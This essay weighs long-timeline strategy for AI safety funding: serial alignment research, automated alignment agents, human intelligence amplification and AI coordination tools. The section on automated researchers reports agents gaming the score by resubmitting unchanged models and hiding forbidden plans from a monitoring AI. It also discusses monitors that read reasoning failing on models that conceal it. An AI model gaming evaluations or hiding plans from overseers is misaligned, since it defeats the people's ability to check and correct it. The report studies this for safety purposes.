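Timing also matters, and more so the later AI arrives. If transformative AI comes in 2050, the relevant S is everything people will have spent on alignment by then, and they will probably spend much of it in the last few years, when the danger is obvious. That total could be enormous even if today's budget is tiny. In that case, an early dollar has a special advantage only if it buys something a later dollar can't.

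### Research that takes many steps

The main reason a long timeline might favour starting alignment research now is that some of the work has to be done in sequence, and more money later can't make up for lost time. Ord counted this serial depth in favour of early research.

Suppose that solving alignment takes five successive steps of four years each. If the work begins at the end of 2026, it finishes at the end of 2046. That is too late if advanced AI arrives in 2042, but well in time if it arrives in 2060, in which case the funder could wait until about 2040 to begin. The need to do the steps in order is therefore a strong reason to start now only if they would take about as long as the time left. Since she knows neither length, starting early is a kind of insurance against running out of time.

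The history of science offers some support for long chains. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Physicists gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Science often corrects bad judgements this way, through repeated attempts that expose mistakes in earlier ones. Alignment researchers may not be able to rely on this process once AI is dangerous enough, because a serious mistake could leave them no chance to correct it. They would have to make and correct their mistakes beforehand, on weaker systems.

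The objection is that early work may not be among the steps a solution requires. Casper observes that AI safety agendas from roughly 2015 to 2020 bear limited resemblance to today's main problems. A researcher who spent those years on the wrong kind of system may have made no progress towards a solution. The argument from serial depth therefore favours early work on questions that will probably still matter after the technology changes, such as how people can check the work of a system that knows more than they do. It gives much less support to fixing the faults of current chatbots.

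### What changes if AI does the research

All of this assumed human researchers, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do some of the work. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery, inventing facts and revealing private information, and gave the agents small open models to fix.

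For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others, built on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a separate AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. An evaluator scored the result and posted it for the other agents to build on. The rules forbade copying the behaviour of a stronger model or training on the test data. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that measurably damaged the target model's general abilities.

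They scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

A model that went from 40% to 85% honest answers would have closed three quarters of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, which made it hard to succeed by exploiting one test.

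Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held when another AI probed the models in open-ended conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the people couldn't run their ideas and improve them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts and so partly luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the human figure is an average of six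 proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in usage fees, while a human researcher cost $150 an hour. There was no detectable difference between 30 runs in which the agents started with a human idea and 30 in which they didn't.

In a test closer to how a company might use such agents, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% of it in the released model. However, the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the score covers only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix.

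Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but in some, the agent tried to hide forbidden plans from the reviewer. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reported. The monitor relied partly on reading the agents' reasoning, which may work less well on future models that are better at hiding what they are doing.

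The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title is more accurate, because the agents need a benchmark and so can only work on failures that people have already learned to measure. Nobody tested whether their fixes would survive extensive further training. Some failures may appear only when an AI works independently for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

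Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, explain why the remaining work may be hard to hand over even to AI agents that aren't trying to sabotage it. Researchers can't release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. People are bad at judging what such evidence shows, and agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people miss.

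They also have to combine evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of failing to detect that a new AI is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own goals. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and would miss the scheming if it were, the chance is at least 10%. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share such assumptions, and they could produce far more studies than people can check.

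Automation therefore weakens the case for some early research and strengthens it for the rest. In the example of five four-year steps, suppose that agents cut three steps to a year each. The chain shrinks from 20 years to 11, and the two steps that agents can't speed up take eight of those years. A funder who expects cheap and capable agents has good reason to leave work on well-measured failures to them, but more reason than before to pay people now for the slow work. That includes finding failures that nobody can yet measure and learning how to check research that its readers don't fully understand.

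Some of that work can begin with existing systems. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts use AI to judge problems whose answers experts already know, which would show whether a method of oversight improves the non-experts' judgement. They also propose hiding errors in research papers and seeing which errors reviewers miss.

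## The case for making people more intelligent

Alignment research can succeed only if researchers can find a solution and recognise it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares doubt that today's researchers can do either. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that alignment is probably solvable but may be too hard for people of present ability. They suggest looking for ways to produce more able people. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment for years before turning to human intelligence amplification, has written a more detailed case and compared the possible methods.

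### Judgement, ideas and foresight

Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about judgement. They think a researcher's belief that she has solved alignment is currently poor evidence that she has. They compare such researchers to alchemists, who regularly convinced themselves that they could make gold. Repeated failures eventually corrected the alchemists, but people building a superintelligence may not be able to rely on that.

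Exceptional people sometimes need less correction from experiments. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could compare a satellite's clock with one on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people somewhat more intelligent than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would expect an idea to work only when it really would.

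They prefer such people to AI as a source of extra intelligence because people come "pre-aligned", with ordinary human emotions and motives. They argue that an AI that could solve alignment would have to be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its answer. The experiments by Chen and colleagues don't refute this, since their AI agents worked only on failures that people already knew how to measure.

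But greater intelligence may not bring better judgement. Einstein spent roughly the last thirty years of his life on a unified field theory that didn't work. Extremely able people might have better ideas about alignment without being much better at telling which ones to trust, although a large group of them could at least check one another's work.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is human intelligence amplification, and X-risk is existential risk), Benson-Tilsen points out that nobody knows how to align an AGI, how to stop progress towards one permanently, or how to persuade almost everyone not to build one for a century. He thinks each of these problems remains unsolved because nobody has had a good enough idea, and that good ideas come from brainpower.

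Greater intelligence could also help people do harm, but Benson-Tilsen expects it to help more with good outcomes because they take more precision to achieve. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deep, and what to do afterwards. It is also much easier to make nuclear material melt down than to get usable power from it.

He adds that some problems allow only one attempt. A company that fails to build a very powerful AI can study the failure and try again, but if it builds one and is wrong about its safety, it may not get another chance, so it has to rely on theory and foresight. He thinks good government is similar, since a country has only one government at a time and can't easily experiment with it.

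The comparison with surgery is less convincing for AI, because building an AGI at all is also a narrow target. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen himself argues that AGI probably requires important ideas that people don't yet have, and that such ideas depend on rare, gifted thinkers. If so, smarter people might also hasten dangerous AI. The argument about single attempts is more convincing, because trial and error will eventually help someone build a powerful system, but making it safe requires more of the foresight that intelligence is supposed to provide.

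Benson-Tilsen also hopes for some social effects. If a great many gifted people were already making progress on cancer and ageing, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI to do it. AI developers who now dismiss outsiders' warnings might also find that harder if the warnings came from people who were obviously cleverer and knew more about AI than they did. He presumes the effect on developers' motives would be modest, because many of them want money or status and would find another justification.

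Yudkowsky and Soares are very uncertain that making people more intelligent would work, and recommend it as one of several approaches. They say AI development has to stop first, because even researchers with enhanced intelligence would need years or decades to solve alignment.

### The reversal test

Many people's first reaction is that making humanity cleverer would do more harm than good. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suggest a way to check whether this reaction comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. They assume a medically safe and affordable method exists, and ask only whether its long-term consequences would be good.

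There is good evidence that people have such a bias. In a survey that Bostrom and Ord describe, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had very reliable electricity, 60.2% wanted to keep what they had and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that others received. Among customers who had that cheaper service, 58.3% wanted to keep it and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

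The test works like this:

1. Someone judges that raising a quantity, in this case intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. They consider whether lowering it would have good consequences.
3. If they think that lowering it would be bad too, they are committed to saying that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than levels slightly above or below it.
4. Most quantities have few local optima, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level happened to be one. The objector therefore needs to explain why it is.
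5. If they have no good explanation, status quo bias probably influenced their original judgement.

An objector may well have a good explanation. For example, evolution has probably made human hearts about the right size, so people should hesitate to make them larger or smaller. Bostrom and Ord don't think this explanation works for intelligence. Larger brains used to be a disadvantage because they needed more food, which was scarce, and made childbirth more dangerous. Abstract reasoning is also much more useful in modern life than it was on the savanna. And evolution favours traits that help people have descendants, which aren't necessarily the traits that help them live well.

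Another explanation is that the change would be too expensive. Someone can think the metric system is better and still doubt that the United States should adopt it. Bostrom and Ord answer that such costs are temporary while the benefits would be permanent, and support this with a thought experiment. A chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, so everyone takes a gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would want to put the chemical back, yet letting it disappear makes people as intelligent as if they had taken the therapy without ever being poisoned.

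An objector can also appeal to risk, or to the view that we should benefit only people who will exist whatever we do. Bostrom and Ord reply that people living now would benefit from abler doctors and inventors, and that uncertainty covers unexpected gains as well as losses. They imagine a group of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The group could not have foreseen literature, music or modern medicine. (It could not have foreseen nuclear weapons either, which matters more here than in the original paper.)

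Benson-Tilsen applies the test to existential risk. He says that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk and that it is implausible that the present level happens to be the safest, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce it. He admits that this isn't really a proof.

The test fails against anyone who rejects Benson-Tilsen's starting point. Someone who thinks AI is by far the greatest danger might believe a less intelligent humanity would be safer, because it would take much longer to build superintelligence. This person doesn't think the present level of intelligence is optimal, so the test gives no reason to suspect them of bias. They may still be wrong, but Benson-Tilsen needs a different argument to show it.

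The test also supports small changes better than large ones because, as Bostrom and Ord note, a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Raising everyone's IQ by five points is a small change, and it would be odd if it were harmful. The change that Benson-Tilsen and Yudkowsky most want, producing people far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, is very large.

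Other philosophers have disputed how much the test can show. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that it is sometimes rational to favour existing things of value because they exist. Someone may reasonably want to keep an old cathedral even when a slightly better building could replace it. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that opponents of enhancement can answer the test in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they believed. The test is best used to expose lazy objections, and it can't show that enhancement is safe.

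### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only method parents can use today. A clinic fertilises several of a couple's eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. It then computes each embryo's polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of a very large number of genetic variants on a trait such as intelligence. The couple can choose the embryo with the highest score.

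The expected gain over choosing at random is roughly

gain in IQ points = E(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here n is the number of embryos and E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score accounts for, after removing the advantages of growing up in a particular family. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the part the score predicts has a standard deviation of 15 × √R² in the general population. A couple's embryos have about half the genetic variance of the general population, so R² must be divided by two.

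With ten embryos, E(n) is about 1.54. If R² is 0.10, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points. The table shows how the gain changes with the number of embryos and the quality of the score.

| Embryos | E(n) | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.20 | R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
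| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |

The last column shows why some well-known estimates are so much higher. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points, and choosing the best of a hundred would add 18.8. The formula gives these figures when R² is 0.50, which means the score predicts half of all variation in IQ.

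*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points, using the much weaker genetic scores of the time. It also found that in large families, the child with the highest genetic score for height usually wasn't the tallest. Choosing the top embryo therefore somewhat improves a couple's chance of having a more intelligent child, but the result still depends a great deal on luck.

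Scores have improved since then. Benson-Tilsen's 2024 survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, cites a score that accounts for over 12% of the variation in IQ. If it did equally well within families, choosing among ten embryos would gain nearly 6 IQ points. It probably does worse, because scores also pick up some effects of family background, which a couple's embryos would share.

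Companies' claims are hard to interpret unless the companies specify the number of embryos. In October 2024 the *Guardian* reported that staff at Heliospect Genomics, an American company, had told prospective customers to expect a gain of more than six IQ points, and that testing 100 embryos could cost $50,000. By the formula, a gain of six points requires an R² of about 0.13 within families if a couple chooses from ten embryos, but only 0.05 if they choose from a hundred, which few couples will ever have.

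Benson-Tilsen points out that collecting eggs is painful, costs more than $10,000 and works poorly for women over about 35. Growing eggs from stem cells would remove this limit on the number of embryos. But the gains from more embryos diminish quickly, since going from ten to a hundred adds only about 3 IQ points when R² is 0.10. The formula also slightly overestimates the gain, because it assumes that the top embryo leads to a birth, and often it won't.

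A gain of 5 IQ points is small for one child, but if everyone gained 5 points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would nearly triple, from about 1.3 in 1,000 to nearly 4. If millions of couples used embryo selection, it could noticeably increase the supply of excellent scientists, but it would hardly ever produce the people Yudkowsky and Soares are hoping for.

### Engineering the genome of a child

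Benson-Tilsen wants there to be many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations (105 IQ points) above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. He thinks people need this much ability because guiding the world safely through the creation of AGI will probably require solving philosophical problems that nobody alive could solve in the few decades available.

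The method he favours is germline engineering, which changes or selects the DNA in sperm, eggs or embryos so that a child inherits the result in every cell. Scientists could do this in several ways:

- They could edit a stem cell at many sites, using a tool such as CRISPR, and then turn it into an egg, a sperm or an embryo.
- In chromosome selection, they would build a genome from the best-scoring chromosomes found in a number of cells.
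- In iterated meiotic selection, they would put cells in a dish through repeated rounds of the division that shuffles genes when the body makes sperm and eggs, and keep the best cells each time.

Benson-Tilsen estimates that scientists could raise the genetic score by ten standard deviations. If the score accounts for a ninth of the variation in IQ, its correlation with IQ is one third, so that increase would raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. If the score accounted for only 6% of the variation within families, the gain would be about 37 points.

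Even 50 points is less than half of what he thinks people need. The remaining 3.7 standard deviations would have to come from luck, and if IQ stayed normally distributed around the new average, about one child in 9,000 would be that lucky. His plan therefore depends on many families using the technology. He says this too, but his reason is that nobody knows how to amplify wisdom or creativity. He hopes that if there are many very intelligent people, some will happen to have those traits too.

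The main obstacle, according to Benson-Tilsen, is epigenetic. Sperm and eggs carry chemical marks on their DNA that affect which genes are active as the embryo develops. A cell that has spent weeks in a dish doesn't have the right marks, and nobody fully understands how to restore them. Benson-Tilsen was still looking for scientists to work on the problem in April 2026, when his post *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (TsviBT, 2026) invited proposals in reproductive epigenetics, chromosome engineering and cell engineering.

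The one famous use of gene editing in human reproduction targeted a single gene, whereas a large increase in intelligence would require changing a great many. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

### Changing adult brains

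Making existing researchers more intelligent would avoid the wait for children to grow up. One idea is to use gene editors to introduce variants associated with higher IQ into adults' brain cells. The editors would have to reach a very large number of cells, and they can damage DNA. Many of the relevant genes also act in childhood, when the brain is still forming. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic guess is that the maximum gain would be two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. He labels the summary table in his survey "made-up numbers", and this estimate deserves similar caution.

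Brain implants that connect a person to a computer may help someone who is paralysed, but Benson-Tilsen doubts they can make anyone much better at original thinking, because nobody knows what the computer should do with signals from the brain. He is more interested in connecting parts of the brain to each other. About half of the human brain is white matter, the wiring that carries signals over long distances, and a prosthesis might carry them faster. Another possibility is to link two people's brains.

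He thinks a prosthesis of this kind would need more than a million connections to have a major effect. In 2024, he estimated that current implants provided fewer than 10,000. Neuralink's first human implant, in January of that year, had 1,024 electrodes. Electrodes also tend to kill more nerve cells than they record from, so inserting a million of them would do unacceptable harm. Linking two brains might take about a hundredth as many connections, but it is less clear what the two people would gain beyond faster communication.

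In a 2026 *FAQ* about whether AGI is coming too soon for genetic methods to help, Benson-Tilsen disputes that adult methods would arrive sooner. Geneticists can learn which variants matter by studying people who already exist, while someone with an idea for enhancing adult brains has to test it on a volunteer and may wait a year for a single result. Animal experiments can show whether an intervention is safe, but they give little evidence of whether it would make a person better at philosophy. He expects adult methods to require a long series of experiments, possibly lasting decades, and says he would probably switch to them if someone set up a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

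His reasoning about the slow experiments is sound. It is also a reason to be unsure about both approaches, because nobody has tested whether children with very high engineered scores would turn out as predicted, and finding out would take about twenty years.

### When the benefits would arrive

Embryo selection is available now, so most of the delay is the time children take to grow up. A child from an embryo chosen in 2027 would turn 20 in about 2048 and 25 in about 2053. Benson-Tilsen thinks 15 to 20 years may be enough for a prodigy, but a researcher who needs a doctorate will take longer. Germline engineering needs further research first. If that took ten years, the first children would start their careers around 2060. A method of making adults more intelligent that took twenty years to develop would be ready in about 2046, only slightly before the children from the 2027 embryos had grown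 up.

These dates are late compared with most forecasts. Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic methods are almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but argues that nobody should be confident that it will. He believes that current systems mostly reproduce skills that people have demonstrated. In the undated *Views on when AGI comes*, he gave very rough guesses of a 3% to 10% chance of AGI within the next 10 to 15 years and a median of around 2075.

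He also argues, in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), that bringing the programme forward helps even if AGI will probably come first. If a plan would save the world whenever it finished, finishing it earlier helps exactly when AGI arrives between the earlier and later dates, so the benefit is the probability of that happening.

In his example, AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, so the median wait is just under 14 years. The people helped by an amplification method take 20 years to grow up, then solve alignment in ten successive stages that last two years each on average. The expected time from the method's first use to a solution is therefore 40 years.

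Call that time T. If the method becomes available in s₁ years instead of s₂, the probability of avoiding disaster rises by

E[0.95ᵀ] × (0.95^s₁ − 0.95^s₂)

The first factor is the chance that the whole plan would finish before AGI, which is about 13.5% if it begins today, 10.4% if it begins in five years and 8.1% if it begins in ten. Starting in five years rather than ten therefore adds 2.3 percentage points. That is a large benefit if the alternative is human extinction, even though the plan fails about nine times out of ten.

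The result depends heavily on the forecast. If AGI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, the same head start is worth nearly 4 points, but at 10% a year it is worth only about 0.4. A 10% yearly chance implies a 7% probability that AGI takes more than 25 years, which is close to the 10% Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in early 2026. People who share his forecast should therefore expect a small benefit, and the hypothetical funder would have to ask whether the same money could do more elsewhere.

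Benson-Tilsen's example assumes that AGI is certain to cause disaster unless the plan succeeds, that the amplified people are certain to solve alignment eventually, and that the plan doesn't affect when AGI arrives. He says that the figures need scaling down. If there is a 50% chance that someone else prevents the disaster and a 50% chance that the amplified people fail, the 2.3 points become about 0.6. He also concedes that it may not be possible to speed up such a programme by five or ten years. This is probably the most important caveat, because a single funder might only bring the programme forward by a few months.

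Neglect is a better reason to think a small amount of money could help. Benson-Tilsen asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work on AI safety or the third to work on speeding up human intelligence amplification. The numbers are illustrative, but he explains the gap well. If most funders expect AGI within ten years, they each pay for projects that would help by then, and projects that would take thirty years to help get nothing. Each funder may be right about which project is best, and the world could still be badly prepared if AGI arrives late.

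He also has an argument about timing. If alignment is too hard for today's researchers but not for amplified ones, then producing those people a year sooner is almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year, since either would give them another year to work on the problem before AGI arrives. But this reason for amplification disappears if today's researchers can solve alignment, or if nobody can.

### Ethical and social objections

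*New cause area*, a post from March 2026, defines reprogenetics as biotechnology that helps parents make genetic choices for their future children. Parents can already make some of these choices, and the prospect of more powerful ones raises several objections.

**Access.** If the technology is expensive, rich families may use it to make their advantages hereditary. Polygenic scores also tend to work less well for people whose ancestry is uncommon in the data, so these people would benefit less even at the same price. Benson-Tilsen expects prices to fall once scientists have worked out the methods, and he wants more research on scores for other populations.

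He sees wide access as a matter of safety as well as fairness. He argues that amplification is safe partly because it would help the moral majority restrain the few people who behave dangerously, but he says this holds only if it is widely available. While only a minority can afford amplification, it could help that minority escape restraint.

Others object that wide access would make the technology pointless. The bioethicist Søren Holm, whom Bostrom and Ord quote, wondered what the status of Eton and Oxford would be if everyone could go there. That is a fair point about competition for a fixed number of places, but it doesn't apply to inventing a vaccine or solving alignment, which benefit other people no matter how clever those people are.

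**Coercion.** A reader of the *FAQ* objected that society's attempts to improve heredity have a terrible record, and that liberal supporters of eugenics also meant well. Benson-Tilsen replies that eugenics is the belief that authorities can decide which traits are good, whereas he wants parents to decide. He proposes legal protection for parents' choices, professional rules against steering those choices, and independent auditors to enforce the rules.

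Those precautions are sensible, but they protect parents from governments and doctors better than from other parents. Another reader worried that people would feel obliged to pay for enhancement so that their children could compete with enhanced ones, and that some would decide not to have children at all. Benson-Tilsen says this would be sad and hopes people will come to see enhancement as a bonus rather than a duty, but nobody could enforce that view.

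The children can't consent either. Benson-Tilsen lists this as a drawback and suggests that the same technology could make them exceptionally healthy. Better health would benefit them, but they could still resent having been created partly to solve a problem that adults couldn't. Enhancing adults would largely avoid this difficulty, since they could choose whether to take the risks.

**Unintended genetic effects.** The reader who raised eugenics also argued that scientists have measured only the small effects of individual genetic variants, and that assuming these effects still add up when someone combines a great many variants would be a grave error. Side effects might take decades to appear.

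This is much more serious for engineering than for selection, because a couple who choose among their own embryos get a child they could have had anyway. Using engineering to raise a genetic score by ten standard deviations produces a combination of variants that no one has ever observed, and no existing data can show that the predictions hold for it.

Evolution also gives us reason to expect trade-offs. If a simple change would make people cleverer without drawbacks, and intelligence helps people have descendants, evolution should probably have made the change already. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law. His answers to it, much like those Bostrom and Ord give to the argument from evolution, show that improvement is possible but don't show which variants are harmless. He accepts that pushing any trait too far is dangerous, so he expects people to stop after a few standard deviations.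 A cautious programme would increase the enhancement gradually and watch how each group of children developed. That would be much safer, but it would add decades to the lead time.

Very intelligent people might use their abilities to take power, or might come to want things that most people would hate. Yudkowsky and Soares think this fear is reasonable, but they expect the problem to be manageable if these people start out visibly altruistic, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in an institution with well-designed incentives.

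Their conditions suit adults better than children. An institution could choose adults with a long record of kindness and enhance them a little at a time. Nobody can observe the character of an embryo, and Benson-Tilsen says that personality is much harder to predict from genes than intelligence is. If a programme began with embryos, its staff could choose whom to trust only after the children had grown up, when they might already be cleverer than the staff.

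## The case for using AI to improve society

Software can reach its users within months, far sooner than children from selected embryos can grow up and start careers. This speed makes AI attractive to people who want a more capable civilisation but doubt they have decades to build one. Raymond Douglas makes an ambitious version of this case in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*. He wants to use AI to make civilisation coherent enough not to destroy itself, and thinks this might deserve higher priority than technical alignment.

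### Douglas's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Almost nobody wants the world to end.
2. If people end it anyway, the cause will therefore be a failure to coordinate, to steer institutions, or to understand what is going on.
3. A society that becomes good enough at these things can avoid most catastrophes of its own making, perhaps forever.
4. AI can lift society to that level before AI itself becomes too dangerous.

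The first premise is probably true, but people can knowingly risk a catastrophe they don't want. Douglas accepts that some would tolerate a substantial risk from misaligned AI in return for medical advances that might save them or their families. Better coordination wouldn't remove disagreement about how much risk to accept, though it might help people find a compromise or help a majority restrain those willing to take the risk. Governments may also need more power to stop the few people who want to do harm. Douglas thinks democratic oversight would then have to become much stronger, or the result could be a stable dictatorship.

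One reader challenged the second premise. People could destroy themselves because nobody understood some danger in time, because the people thinking about it weren't capable enough, or because they were confused about ethics. If "understanding" covers all of this, the premise is hard to deny but means little more than that catastrophes come from mistakes. If it means only making good use of what people already know, a well-coordinated society could still build a lethal AI because nobody had discovered that it was lethal, so alignment research would be as necessary as ever. Douglas admitted he was unsure how to define the category.

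Another reader guessed that the threshold in the third premise doesn't exist, because improving a society's judgement is an endless task. Douglas agreed that the realistic goal is a tipping point after which society can keep solving new problems. If there is no tipping point either, better tools might still lower the risk for a while, but they couldn't replace alignment. The threshold could also be so high that people would have to live like drones in a hive to reach it. Douglas thinks this is unlikely, because society would need to rule out only a fairly small number of things.

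If AI can't improve society, simpler technology might still improve it somewhat. A reader suggested that the most successful recent tool of this kind is probably Community Notes on the social network X, which uses a simple algorithm to decide which corrections readers see. The plan to use AI also fails if AI can improve society only after somebody has built a dangerous system.

Douglas ranks this work so high mainly because a society past the threshold could postpone the alignment problem for as long as necessary. Its members would see that nobody can yet build a superintelligence safely, and would agree to wait. He adds that small improvements are useful on their own, that people can build many of the tools without anyone's permission, and that a society that reasons better is more likely to invest in further improving its reasoning.

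He makes the claim tentatively. In reply to readers, he said the approach was very hard but "not obviously harder" than aligning powerful AI, and that the two were probably complementary. This supports doing both more than it supports putting alignment second, since waiting for a solution to alignment only makes sense if somebody is working on one.

### What the tools would do

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes a service that people could query like a search engine to get forecasts as good as a superforecaster's. A health minister could ask how likely a new virus is to reach her country by March. Other tools would flag sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or show how often a politician's earlier statements on a subject have been right.

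An AI with access to an institution's internal records could also check the institution's public claims against them and report contradictions to an oversight body. *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* (2026) gives the example of the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions.

**Negotiation.** Each party would have an AI delegate that represents its preferences. The delegates would explore possible deals through a neutral mediator and bring a proposal back to the parties. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that rival AI companies might find an alternative to racing each other this way. People preparing for climate negotiations have already used AI in a simpler way, to combine their positions and notice perspectives they had missed, according to *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global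 climate negotiations* (2025), a World Economic Forum article by the founders of the company that supplied the software.

One of the people behind the coordination sketches pointed readers to a theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that limits what any mediator can do. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know only what an item is worth to themselves, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Because each can gain by misstating their value, no voluntary system without an outside subsidy can get them to make every deal that would benefit both. The best possible system completes a sale only when the buyer values the item at least 0.25 more than the seller does. Their average combined gain is then 9/64, about 16% less than the 1/6 they would get from making every beneficial deal.

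A cleverer AI can't eliminate this loss if both parties are perfectly rational. In practice, reputation, repeated dealings and negotiating over more issues at once may reduce it.

AI could help verify some agreements that would otherwise fail because neither side can check the other's compliance without seeing its secrets. For example, two AI developers that had agreed to limit the size of their models could hire an AI auditor to inspect each company's records, answer a few agreed questions and then delete the data. Similar systems could serve as arms inspectors that both sides trust not to leak secrets. These auditors are among the harder tools to build, because they would have to be extremely reliable to be useful.

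**Research on institutions.** Douglas expects AI to automate some research in political science and game theory. For example, before anyone signs a treaty, AI could search the draft for a clause that would let one member block every inspection. But a person planning a coup could use the same tool to look for weaknesses in a constitution.

Most coordination tools can also be used for harm. A confidential negotiator could help companies fix prices, and a tool for making binding commitments could help someone make credible threats. *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* therefore recommends speeding up only carefully chosen versions, but says that nobody has yet shown convincingly which versions those are.

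Companies will build many of these tools anyway. Forethought estimates that extra effort might bring forward the most profitable ones by only weeks or months, and less profitable ones by many months or even years. A few months could matter if they mean people have a protective tool before the danger arrives. Forethought suggests that around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such applications now, though the percentage is a rough guess. Plenty of customers will buy software that summarises meetings, so the hypothetical funder should pay for treaty verification first.

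### MacAskill's proposals

In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill worries less about whether companies will invent good AI advisers than about whether the right people will use them in time. He guesses that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. Governments may be slow to adopt it because of privacy rules, procurement procedures or mistaken beliefs about how useful it is. The most important decisions may also come while AI is improving faster than officials can get used to it.

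He wants developers to build tools for forecasting, diplomacy and policy advice sooner, and governments to be ready to use them. He also proposes an independent agency that would rate AI models on whether they help users form correct beliefs and make good decisions. For example, a model would lose marks for true but misleading statements, or for failing to recognise when it was inventing an explanation.

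MacAskill's most unusual proposal is for donors to pay for research done by AI on macrostrategy, the largest questions about humanity's prospects. Once AI is good enough at this research, they could buy the computing power to do a great deal of it. He thinks donors could usefully spend very large sums this way just before AGI arrives. If he is right, the funder has a reason to keep some money in reserve, as Ord's argument for flexible resources also implied. But she would need early access to the best models and a way to tell good strategic research from research that only sounds good.

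### Objections to the plan

People once had similar hopes for the internet. One reader told Douglas that someone in 1980 who heard about both the internet and a model like Claude 4 would have expected the internet to help people coordinate and make sensible decisions far more than the model would, yet the internet did rather little. Another reader remembered the early internet as surprisingly cooperative and said it got worse after Facebook began measuring engagement and learned that rage increases it.

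Douglas expects current AI to make things both better and worse by default, but thinks it has some advantages over the internet. The problems are more obvious and pressing, the average head of a leading AI company is at least somewhat worried about causing extinction, and few companies control the technology. Much of the benefit would come from helping a small number of powerful people make better decisions. These are real differences, but AI companies also profit when people use their products more, the incentive the second reader blamed for ruining social media. Independent ratings would give the companies some reason to resist that incentive.

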